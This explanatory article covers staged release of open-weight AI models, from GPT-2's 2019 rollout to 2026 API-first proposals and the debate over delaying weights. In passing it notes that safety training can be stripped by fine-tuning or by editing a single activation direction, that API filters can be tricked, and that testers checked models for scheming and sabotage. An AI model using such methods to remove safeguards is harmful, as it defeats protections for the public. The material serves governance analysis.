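# Staged release of open-weight AI models: API access before weights

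## What staged release means and what happened with GPT-2

Staged release means opening up an AI model in steps instead of all at once. The steps can differ by model size, user group or type of access. In one form, a developer who plans to let anyone download a model first offers it as an online service for a while, then publishes the files. The term became common in AI research in 2019, when OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four stages over nine months.

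The main thing a developer publishes or withholds is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion of them. Anyone who has the weights and adequate hardware can run the model, train it further on their own material (fine-tuning) and pass it on. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Under API (application programming interface) access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send requests over the internet and receive the outputs.

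A developer who runs an API can log requests, filter them, close an account or switch the model off. Switching it off stops further harm but does not undo harm that users have already done. Once the weights are published, the developer can do none of this to the copies other people run. Filters and monitoring on the developer's servers do not cover those copies. Safety training, which teaches the model to refuse harmful requests, stays in the weights, but further training can remove it. Taking the file down from a website leaves every existing copy working. Because a developer can move from an API to open weights but cannot move back, the case for staged release is that the API should come first.

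### Solaiman's gradient

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 on six levels of access. Irene Solaiman, who had been the lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, wrote the paper at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models.

| Level | Developer's control | Outside scrutiny | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Complete | Only of what the developer chooses to show | Gopher (DeepMind) |
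| Gradual or staged | Falls with each step | Grows with each step | GPT-2 (OpenAI) |
| Hosted, through a web page or app | Can revoke access | Typing inputs and reading outputs | Midjourney |
| API | Can track users, cap their usage and block them | Systematic testing, sometimes fine-tuning | GPT-3 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Little beyond a licence that is hard to enforce | Close study of the model itself | OPT-175B (Meta) |
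| Fully open, with data and code | Almost none | The widest | BLOOM (BigScience) |

The second row differs from the others because it describes a route through the other levels over time. Solaiman wrote that developers should use the intervals between stages to watch for malicious use and study possible harms. These intervals had no standard length, and serious research on social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years. Gating, where the developer admits only people who apply or accept conditions, can be added at several levels. It works better for a hosted model, where the developer can revoke access, than for a download, because researchers share files within their own circles. Solaiman still considered gating a worthwhile barrier.

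Two years later, *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) argued that discussion of release had become too narrow, because a component can be available without being accessible. Its co-authors included members of EleutherAI, a collective committed to open models, and of the Center for AI Safety, though the paper noted that not every co-author endorsed every point. They split access into resourcing (hardware and money), technical usability (skills and interfaces) and utility (what the model is good for, in which languages, at what length). They estimated that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B required at least $200,000 worth of graphics processors, even when the model was compressed. Yet other companies sold access to the same model for a few dollars per million tokens (word fragments), and small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. So the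 cost of hardware deters a lone misuser only until someone else hosts the model or makes a smaller version.

The 2025 paper did not change the view that releasing weights is irreversible. A developer can block an API user at any time, but people with the right hardware can keep downloaded weights and run them unobserved. Solaiman and colleagues also favoured staging with a set time frame for publishing the weights, because it helps people understand the threats and trust the process.

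### Four sizes in nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of web text. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of coherent prose, though getting a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), warned that the model could be misused for misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive social media posts, spam and phishing. The company published the smallest version with a technical paper, but withheld the larger versions' weights, the training code and the dataset. It called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit their number at first and give the field time for discussion.

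*The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes how OpenAI reached the decision. Staff had been trying out the model during 2018, and some urged colleagues not to release it before the American midterm elections. A senior member of OpenAI told Shevlane that the motive was partly concern about misuse and partly symbolic. In this person's view, if the field did not start changing its publication habits while the stakes were low, it would not be ready when they were high. OpenAI was also in some hurry, because in January 2019 Google researchers had listed generating long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a related system, and OpenAI wanted to frame the subject first.

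In the February post, OpenAI promised to discuss the strategy again in six months but did not announce any stages. It first used the phrase "staged release" in a May update.

| 2019 | Parameters | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Technical paper, code for sampling text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of its report, a model-sharing contract |
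| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

The early posts gave slightly lower figures for the three smaller sizes. The last step came on 5 November 2019, 264 days after the announcement and the day The Next Web published *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?*. Other developers had released larger language models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of the whole process.

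Four research groups, at Cornell, the Middlebury Institute, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, worked with the larger GPT-2 models before their public release. They received the model under a non-commercial contract, used it through a private sampling interface, or both. The standard terms required partners to submit any manuscript 30 days in advance and get OpenAI's written approval to publish, which OpenAI could refuse only on safety grounds.

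### What OpenAI learned

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports the results. The most influential came from a survey by Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch. OpenAI generated 300 news stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of one New York Times article about a seized North Korean cargo ship. A program removed stray advertisements and similar text, and nobody hand-picked the stories. About 200 people per model, recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, each read one story and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain added up the ratings and rescaled them to run from 1 to 10.

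The mean score was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. Only the first gap was statistically significant, although the full model's best stories scored higher than the 774-million-parameter model's best. Many respondents noticed that the stories lost coherence, and some suspected fake news, but none said they doubted that a human had written them. These results are fairly weak evidence for a general claim because the surveys used only one topic and one prompt. The surveys also ran one after another by model size, so differences between the groups of respondents may account for part of the gaps. An earlier Cornell experiment, in which a person selected the better samples, did include real articles for comparison. OpenAI reported in August that 72% of one group found the synthetic text credible, compared with 83% for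 the New York Times.

OpenAI took the small second gap as a reason to publish the full model. This reasoning is somewhat circular, since the last step added little partly because OpenAI had already released a nearly equal model in August. Staging by size tends to produce this result whenever the steps are small.

OpenAI trained a classifier to tell GPT-2's output from human-written web pages, and it was about 95% accurate on the full model, where guessing would give 50%. A much simpler detector had managed 88% on the smallest model and 74% on the largest when the models sampled freely, so text from larger models was harder to detect. Fine-tuning also made detection harder, and the accuracy of one of OpenAI's detectors fell to 76% once the generator had been adapted to Amazon reviews. Even a 95% accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms when synthetic text is rare. Suppose one post in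 a hundred on a website is synthetic and the detector misclassifies 5% of both synthetic and human posts. Out of 10,000 posts, it will flag 95 of the 100 synthetic ones and 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five flags in six are false. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% accuracy or better.

The Middlebury group fine-tuned GPT-2 on four sets of extremist writing (right-wing, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist), and the text it generated matched each ideology fairly well. In a small test, an existing detector built by other researchers caught a much smaller share of this text than of ordinary GPT-2 output.

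OpenAI watched public forums for misuse and found talk of it but no working tools or campaigns. The talk had faded by mid-May, and the people involved showed little technical skill, so Solaiman and colleagues attributed it to the press coverage of the launch. They acknowledged that this method could not detect misuse by states or sophisticated criminals. It also cannot show whether the delay kept a useful tool from misusers or the tool was not much use to them.

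### The reaction

Most academic researchers in the field disliked the decision. A day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported that they considered the model nothing special and the secrecy a way to get media attention. Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys* also reported accusations of a publicity stunt. Shevlane argues that researchers reacted this way because progress in the field is incremental and they are touchy about credit, so a laboratory that calls its model newly dangerous also seems to be claiming a breakthrough. One researcher joked on Twitter that GPT-2 was now dangerous because it had beaten the previous record on a standard test by 0.8 points.

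The fullest case against withholding GPT-2 came from Hugh Zhang of Stanford, in The Gradient article *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. Zhang argued that society has to restrict destructive technologies, such as engineered viruses, but that the best defence against deceptive ones, such as Photoshop, is to spread them widely, because they lose most of their power once people know what they can do. Zhang added that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse, and that research would suffer if others copied the policy. Yet Zhang accepted that a short delay might be sensible for a dangerous deceptive technology, provided that OpenAI committed to a release date, which it did not do in February.

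On the other side, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* rejected the comparison with Photoshop, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Researchers in the debate had borrowed an idea from computer security, that disclosure helps defenders. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) concluded that this benefit is probably weaker in AI, which gave the case against release some theoretical support.

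Other critics accepted some caution but objected to how OpenAI handled the release. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have released the weights, but objected that the company had hinted at danger without giving evidence. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access, because auditors who depend on the developer for access may fear losing it if they publish something unflattering. This worry seems reasonable given the terms that OpenAI's partners signed.

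### The replication

Staged release works only while nobody else publishes an equivalent model. By August, OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and most of them kept their versions private. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, rebuilt the 1.5-billion-parameter model and announced that he would publish it, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy describes his frustrations with Google's software and its documentation, which suggests that the obstacles were engineering problems more than a lack of secret knowledge.

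In August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI's final release, two master's students at Brown University, Gokaslan and Cohen, and their colleagues released the weights of a full-size model, *OpenGPT-2*. The students had no previous experience in language modelling. The group adapted the public code of another text generator, Grover, and rebuilt the training data from links shared on Reddit. They estimated that the cloud computing, which Google donated, cost about $50,000. On most of the standard tests, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's. They argued that OpenAI's strategy depended on replication being hard, that many others could do what they had done, and that large models were the best available tool for detecting generated text.

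If their model was as good as the tests suggest, the staged release kept weights of this quality from the public for about six months, not nine. Training a model of GPT-2's grade now costs about $73, down from $43,000 in 2019, according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). In 2023, people were still downloading the substitute for the withheld dataset nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

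### Size is not access

GPT-2 is an imperfect precedent for releasing an API before the weights, because OpenAI staged the release by model size and offered the public no API. At each step OpenAI released a set of weights that it could not take back, and only the size of the model limited the risk. OpenAI had no record of how the public used the models, so it had to search forums for signs of misuse. Outsiders without a partnership could study only the smaller versions and guess at the largest.

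During an API stage, the public uses the same model that the developer plans to publish, and the developer can monitor its use and withdraw it. The drawback is that people use it with filters that the downloaded copy will lack. In GPT-2's 2019 release, the only similar arrangement was a private sampling interface for partners. In 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a commercial API but kept the weights private. A closer early parallel is Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered as a hosted service in 2022 before the planned release of its weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked after 12 days.

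## The case for offering an API first

The case for an API stage is that nobody can recall published weights, so a developer should learn as much as possible about a model before publishing them. Tests before release miss some hazards because a few testers working for a few weeks try fewer things than the public will. Public use of a hosted model exposes some of these hazards while the developer can still respond. The API stage also gives people who defend computer networks or screen orders for synthetic DNA time to prepare for what attackers will be able to do with the model.

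An API stage may not expose hazards, because the developer has to recognise misuse in its logs, and misuse of a filtered service may not resemble misuse of a downloaded copy. Defenders can prepare only if they know about the model and have time to act before the weights are released.

### From GPT-3 to a general recommendation

OpenAI made an early version of this argument in 2020, when it launched the GPT-3 API. OpenAI (2024) recalled its reasons in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that had asked for views on open weights. It said that revenue from the API would help pay for research, safety and policy work. It also said that it could not predict how people would use the model, so it felt "inherently safer" to start with an API and broaden access over time. Because OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to choose an API,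 it is hard to tell how much safety mattered in the decision.

The comment's best evidence is that OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted state-backed groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 to help with cyberattacks. OpenAI could not have done this if the weights had been public. This is a good argument for hosting, but it supports permanent hosting better than a temporary API stage, because the same groups could switch to a downloaded copy on the day the weights are released. After that, the only remaining benefits of the API stage are what was learned and prepared during it.

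OpenAI also argued for a temporary stage. If rigorous tests show that a model poses severe risks, the developer could warn infrastructure providers or limit the API before wide release, giving others time and motivation to prepare. OpenAI compared this to responsible disclosure in computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw keeps it private for a while so that defenders can patch their systems. It expected frontier capabilities to spread eventually whatever any one company did, so society would need the defences. It wanted developers to assess catastrophic risk only for models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to build. For open-weight models, it wanted the tests to include versions that a malicious user had fine-tuned.

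The wider approach got its name from Toby Shevlane, whose thesis described the GPT-2 decision. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defines it as controlled, arm's-length interaction with an AI system in place of open distribution. The developer has to restrict what users can do and stop them from getting around the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system. This is easier when the system stays in the cloud. Shevlane wanted to keep dangerous capabilities away from most people while preserving access to safe ones, and he proposed structured access as an alternative to distribution, not as a step towards it.

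*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023), a report from the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), left more room for later publication of weights. It focused on models that often match or beat people across a broad range of cognitive tasks. Seger and colleagues thought that the models of 2023 arguably did not pose the most extreme risks, but that some later ones would be too risky to open, "at least initially". Like earlier researchers, they expected openness to help defenders less in highly capable AI than in ordinary software. Attackers can fine-tune a model to add dangerous capabilities, while defenders need a long time to find flaws and often have no simple fix. Even when a fix exists, nobody can make users install it, and malicious users have good reason not to.

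They recommended that developers assess the risks of modified versions before deciding whether to open a model, and consider staged release or structured access for researchers and auditors. They also wanted shared standards for releasing each component of a model, and government enforcement where the stakes are high enough. A model held back now could become safe to open later as society's defences improve.

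The Partnership on AI, whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, gave similar advice in its October 2023 deployment guidance. It advised developers of frontier models to start with staged rollouts and restricted access, and to consider open availability once they had demonstrated adequate safeguards.

### Thinking Machines' proposal

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) gives a more detailed plan. The company published it on 31 July, soon after releasing two open-weight language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Thinking Machines considers safe open-weight models a public good because they let people outside a few laboratories inspect and change what the developers built. It cites Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, as a reason for caution. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that this model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across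 every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. With open weights, a model like this would help defenders patch software, but it would also help attackers break into whatever remained unpatched.

The company's plan depends on whether the model is safe and whether the surrounding ecosystem is ready. Safety covers which harmful tasks the model can complete, how accessible it is, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. Readiness means that organisations can patch their systems early or catch attacks in progress, and that defenders have AI tools that work at scale. A model that is too risky today can become acceptable without any change to its weights if the defences around it improve.

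Defenders have to work with a capable model to prepare for it, but each expansion of access lets in more people who might misuse it. Thinking Machines would therefore start with API access for a limited group, open it to the public under monitoring, and eventually publish the weights. It could also offer fine-tuning on its own servers before publishing the weights.

| Access | Who gets it | Purpose |
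|---|---|---|
| Early use through an API | Defenders | Find weaknesses, patch systems, anticipate misuse |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Vetted defenders | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| White-box access to the model's internals | Vetted safety researchers | Study how safeguards fail and what the model can do at worst |
| Monitored use | The public | Observe patterns of misuse before the controls come off |

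Parts of this have precedents. Anthropic gave a small group of trusted organisations early access to Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing so that they could prepare for its public release. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had fine-tuned a model to find and fix software vulnerabilities. White-box access is included because an ordinary API exposes too little of the model. Thinking Machines notes that only open weights allowed researchers to learn how shallow refusal training is, and that they could remove it by editing a single direction in a model's internal activity.

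Hosted fine-tuning carries more risk of misuse than an ordinary API but less than published weights. The company runs such a service, Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in the stage it proposes.

Thinking Machines warns that the stages must move quickly enough that defenders' findings stay relevant. Capabilities advance fast, and months of studying one model are less useful if a stronger one arrives. Thinking Machines also says that the stages do not automatically end with the release of weights, because each step should depend on evidence about the model and the defences. It has not yet settled what evidence would justify a step, how to treat uncertainty, what should halt progress, or how to measure readiness, so for now a developer could use the plan to defend almost any timetable.

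The company's staff tested the Inkling models' knowledge and practical skill in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also tested how the models responded to other harmful requests and how well they could tell harmful prompts from harmless look-alikes in 17 languages. The results were in line with those of other open-weight models. Four outside organisations got early access: Scale AI tested for general misuse, Handshake AI examined how the models treated vulnerable users, FAR.AI covered weapons and cyberattacks, and Apollo Research covered scheming and sabotage. The company also fine-tuned the models to find out the worst they could do.

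Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It acknowledged that neither model was at the frontier. All three kinds of evidence came from tests rather than from public use of the model. Inkling is therefore a reasonable example of worst-case testing, but it provides little evidence of how well an API stage works.

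### Sorting models by risk

A proposal from China would require an API stage, or something like it, for only some models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, the developer of the GLM models. The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model's weights with documentation and basic safety practices. A yellow-zone model gets a restricted or staged release, which can mean access for vetted researchers or an API while the developer evaluates whether to release the weights. The developer suspends release of a red-zone model.

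The developer chooses a zone by considering where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what a well-resourced attacker could make it do, and how much harm society can absorb. A capability counts as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, because safety training is the only safeguard left once the weights are released. An attacker can undo that training with a small number of harmful examples, and can prompt the model itself to write them.

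This scheme delays ordinary models less than Thinking Machines' plan does, because developers can release green-zone weights immediately. Its rule for when to stop is also clearer. But Tse and colleagues leave the choice of zone to a "holistic judgment", so two developers could still put the same model in different zones. They cite the staged release of GLM-5.3, Z.AI's own model, as a working example.

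A European proposal from the year before relied more on controlling who could download the weights. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) wanted most systems to stay open, but suggested that only credentialed researchers be allowed to download frontier models that exceed a safety threshold and still offer clear scientific benefit. They took the idea from biomedical databases such as UK Biobank. They also asked whether some future models would be too capable to release safely at any tier of openness, which would leave most of the world without access.

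### A temporary stage or a permanent limit

People who want an API first may disagree about what should come next. Some expect to publish the weights but want evidence and time first. Others would keep frontier weights on the developer's servers for as long as the danger lasts, perhaps permanently. The term "staged release" obscures this difference. *Staged release*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the term has become vaguer since GPT-2 and that people now mostly use it for models that are only ever available through an API. Thinking Machines hopes to publish weights but does not promise to. Seger and colleagues would accept either outcome, depending on the model.

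Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which has published no weights of its own, asks for testing instead of an API stage. On 27 July 2026, after Anthropic had declined to sign an industry letter defending open weights, he wrote that the company had never advocated banning them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). In the statement on Anthropic's website, he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs. He also wanted mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biology and alignment, and would have to be global to work.

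Amodei wanted the tests to settle whether open weights add risk. He doubted that broad access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, for example, he thought a capable model might help attackers weaponise a virus quickly, while defence against it would take years even in the best case. If he is right, an API stage of a few weeks would give very little protection against biological attack. It would be more useful against cyberattacks, where defenders can sometimes patch a system in days.

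Critics questioned Anthropic's motives. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had already said that scrutiny of open weights could amount to regulatory capture, meaning rules that protect the largest companies from competition (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). In August he said that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences (Fortune, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, 2026). Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, accused the company of wanting to ban everything that makes these models good. He objected mainly to its complaint about distillation, which he considered a form of learning and not theft. He objected to the complaint especially because it came from a company that had paid authors a large settlement over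 pirated books.

These replies give reasons to distrust Anthropic, but they do not show that testing open and closed models alike would be a mistake. A better objection is that the statement leaves open what should happen when an open-weight model fails. Scott Alexander raised a version of this objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. The industry expects open-weight models to have dangerous hacking capabilities within a year, so support for harmless ones does not resolve the more important question of what to do about dangerous ones. Under a mandatory test, a model that fails could be delayed until defences improve, or banned.

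### How AI safety writers divide

Writers who take catastrophic risk from AI seriously disagree about open weights. Sam Marks (2023) proposed something close to an API stage in *Thoughts on open source AI*, posted that November on LessWrong, a forum where many of these writers publish. Marks suggested that a developer should find out what new harms a model would enable, disclose them, help society defend itself, and only then publish the weights. Marks took the idea from cryptography. When Google broke SHA-1, a widely used security function, it published proof that the attack worked but withheld the details for 90 days to give people time to stop using it.

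Marks's scheme would have no such deadline, so if a defence took ten years, the developer would have to wait ten years. Marks saw that this gives other parties little reason to hurry and suggested fining those who delay. A fixed period would avoid the problem, but the weights would then come out whether or not anyone was ready. One commenter thought the plan would amount to a ban, because nobody could show that a model enables no new harms when users can fine-tune it and combine it with other tools. Marks endorsed the post only about 50%, mainly because he was not confident that evaluators could anticipate all the harms.

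In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) guessed that publishing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. He stressed that this estimate was very uncertain. Most of the expected deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he said killed around 30 million people, so his estimate implies an added chance of about 0.3% a year. He would still not campaign against such releases.

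He still thought the benefits probably outweighed the deaths, because open weights help outside researchers work on the larger danger of AI systems escaping human control. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. His view would change once models could substantially speed up AI research or survive and copy themselves without human help. He also wrote that open weights would matter much less if companies gave safety researchers better access to their models. An API stage with white-box access for researchers would provide some of the research benefit before the weights are public.

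Zvi Mowshowitz is much more opposed to publishing weights. In *AI #179 Part 2*, he argued in the summer of 2026 that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this, since anyone can remove their restrictions. He defended Amodei's statement as entirely reasonable. For research, he preferred white-box access without a public download, and he warned against repeating the release of the first Llama, when Meta gave many people download links and the weights leaked. On this view, an API stage is useful only if the developer can continue it instead of releasing the weights.

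Alexander shares some of the worry but would not spend political capital on a ban. He estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones, and thinks this lead gives society time to notice dangers and prepare. He also expects governments to act after the first serious hacks or a small biological attack, but admits that AI might improve so fast that no small attack comes before a large one.

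Alexander's six months are also relevant to the API stage. If people have already seen from closed models what a new open-weight model can do, they learn less from a further delay. The argument for delay is therefore strongest for an open-weight model that is near or ahead of the closed frontier.

### A worked example

A simple inequality shows what the disagreement depends on. Delay pays when

p × q × (1 − s) × H + D > B × T

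The left side is the harm that the delay prevents plus the value of preparation, and the right side is the benefit that users lose by waiting. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe any real model. H, D and B are in the same arbitrary units.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model has a severe hazard | 0.02 |
| q | Chance that the stage reveals the hazard and the developer changes the release | 0.25 |
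| s | Share of the harm that substitutes would cause anyway | 0.5 |
| H | Size of the harm | 1,000 |
| D | Value of defenders' preparation | 0 |
| B | Weekly benefit of open weights | 0.5 |
| T | Weeks of delay | 4 |

The left side is 0.02 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 2.5, and the right side is 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the delay is worthwhile. If other available models would cause 80% of the harm anyway (s = 0.8), the left side falls to 1 and the delay is no longer worthwhile. The break-even point is s = 0.6. Preparation can make the delay worthwhile even at s = 0.8 if D is more than 1 unit, which is the benefit of two weeks of open weights.

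The length of the stage matters because q depends on T. Suppose that each week has the same chance of revealing a hazard that nobody has found yet. A 25% chance over four weeks then means about 7% a week. With s back at 0.5, the net gain is greatest at about five weeks and is negative by the eleventh. If rivals publish similar models in the meantime, s rises and the best time to end the stage comes sooner.

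A discovery counts towards q only if the developer acts on it. A company that will release the weights on a fixed date regardless of what it finds has a q of zero, so its delay can help only by giving defenders time to prepare.

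## The case against delaying the weights

People who oppose delay argue that it prevents little harm, greatly burdens researchers and small users, and lets a few companies decide who gets access. Most of them were arguing against permanent restrictions or a legal ban, so some of their points are much weaker against a developer who chooses to wait a few weeks.

### How much harm a delay prevents

A delay can only prevent harm that the release would have added. Critics call this the marginal risk, meaning the risk beyond that already posed by existing models, search engines and other tools. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for assessing it, adapted from threat modelling in computer security. The paper was led from Princeton and Stanford, and several of its 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in openness,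 including Meta, Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla AI and the Open Source Initiative.

One of their examples was the use of AI to find vulnerabilities in software.

| Step | Question | Answer for vulnerability detection in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states search software for flaws |
| Existing risk | How bad is the problem without open models? | Attackers already have automated tools, and need only one flaw |
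| Existing defences | What protects people now? | Defenders search for flaws first, use several layers of protection and pay outsiders who report bugs |
| Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of attackers succeeding this way with an open model |
| New defences | How easily can society adapt? | Language models also improve the defenders' tools |
| Assumptions | What would change the answer? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools, and better models do not tip the balance towards attackers |

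Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. They also doubted that a company hosting a closed model could reliably spot this misuse, because attackers and defenders make the same requests. An API stage would have the same problem.

The assumptions in the last row look much less reliable in 2026, given how well Claude Mythos Preview finds vulnerabilities, so the conclusion of low risk should not carry over to an open-weight model with similar abilities. The assumption about access also supports a release stage in which defenders get the model first.

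Kapoor and colleagues reached a very different conclusion when they applied the same framework to sexual images of real people made without their consent. They found that open image models added considerable risk, because people could fine-tune them to depict a particular person and run them on a phone or laptop. But they also expected people to keep misusing the models already released, whatever safeguards later models had. So although open models can be harmful as a group, delaying one more prevents very little harm unless the new model is much better at the harmful task.

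There are two good replies to this objection. First, weak evidence of risk does not show that the risk is low. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete, but said that this did not make those studies wrong. Second, the framework covers only threats that somebody has already identified. Its designers acknowledged that it does not weigh risks against benefits and that it leaves out "unknown unknowns". An API stage is supposed to find mainly these unknown hazards.

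Hugging Face argued in its 2024 comment to the NTIA that open weights are riskier than an API only if the misuse requires a kind of fine-tuning that the API does not offer, software can easily recognise the harmful output, and the API's safeguards withstand basic attempts to get around them. If users can easily trick the hosted model, an API stage does little to restrain them, though the developer may still learn something from watching them.

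### What researchers and small users lose

The best evidence on how researchers use open models comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) reviewed about 550 papers published between 2019 and 2024 that mentioned one of eight families of open models. They found 258 whose research needed the weights. For comparison, they also examined 137 papers that used closed models.

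They sorted the work into eight uses. Five require the weights:

- continued pretraining, which expands a model's general knowledge
- compression, which makes a model cheaper to run
- combining models
- modifying the model itself
- measuring how models and hardware perform together

Fine-tuning a model and examining its internals also mostly require the weights, because companies offer only limited versions of both through APIs. Only prompting, where the researcher sends inputs and studies the outputs, works equally well without the weights, and researchers who used closed models did almost nothing else.

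This shows that weights make many kinds of research possible, but not what share of all research needs them, because Miller and colleagues looked for papers that did. They also compared open models with closed ones, not with models whose weights are released late. Of the 100 GPT-2 papers they reviewed, 49 needed the weights, even though OpenAI had taken nine months to release the full model. A delay postpones this work rather than preventing it. A delay is still more harmful now than in 2019, because a better model may replace the delayed one within months.

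Miller and colleagues noted that developers could in theory offer much deeper access through an API. Companies have little incentive to, since they want to protect their intellectual property, competitive position and revenue. These concerns should be much weaker for a developer that is about to publish the weights anyway. Such a developer could offer hosted fine-tuning and access to the model's internals, as Thinking Machines proposes, without exposing much that it hopes to keep secret. It would still have to fund the service and monitor it for misuse.

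Even a generous API has drawbacks for researchers. Hugging Face complained that developers hide the probabilities behind a model's answers, alter inputs and outputs without saying so, and withdraw old versions, so nobody can repeat an experiment. Blocks meant to stop misuse also stop good-faith researchers. A developer could avoid most of this by promising to keep one version available and later releasing the weights of that same version.

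For people who only want to use a model, an API can be the better option. Most of the open models in the CSET study had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, few enough to run on one graphics processor or a small cluster. The largest open models are much larger, and many laboratories and small firms would have to rent access to them even if the weights were released.

Delaying the weights most hurts people who cannot send their data to somebody else's server. Kapoor and colleagues gave healthcare and finance as examples, and OpenAI's *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) mentioned governments and institutions whose data must stay in the country. A hospital in this position gets no benefit from the model until the weights are published.

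Harry Godfrey, who runs the Little Tech Association, a trade group for nearly 200 start-ups, said that a ban on open models would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). This may be true of a ban, but under a delay these companies would keep every open model they already use.

### Who decides

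During an API stage, the developer chooses who may use the model, for what, and when the stage ends. Kapoor and colleagues objected that the developer of a closed model alone decides what behaviour is acceptable, even as people come to depend on the model. Several organisations also worry about this concentrated control, for different reasons.

EleutherAI, the research collective, told the NTIA that open weights let many more people than the few in industry laboratories investigate how to make models safer, and let a wider range of people audit them. An API stage would address part of this concern if it gave outside researchers good access and the developer did not pick only friendly ones.

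American courts have treated source code as expression protected by the First Amendment, and Mozilla told the NTIA that a similar argument could apply to sharing model weights. The NTIA noted that the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thinks there is no general right to distribute weights. Even if Mozilla is right, the First Amendment restricts only the government, so the argument doesn't apply to a company that chooses to delay releasing its weights.

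The Open Source Initiative, which decides which software licences count as open source, was working on a definition of open-source AI in 2024. One of its staff, Stefano Maffulli, co-authored Kapoor and colleagues' paper. The Initiative's distinctive interest is in the terms on which people receive a model. As Miller and colleagues use the term, an open-source model needs public weights, documented training data, and a licence to use, study, change and share it freely. By that standard, a model in an API stage is not open source, but neither are many models with downloadable weights.

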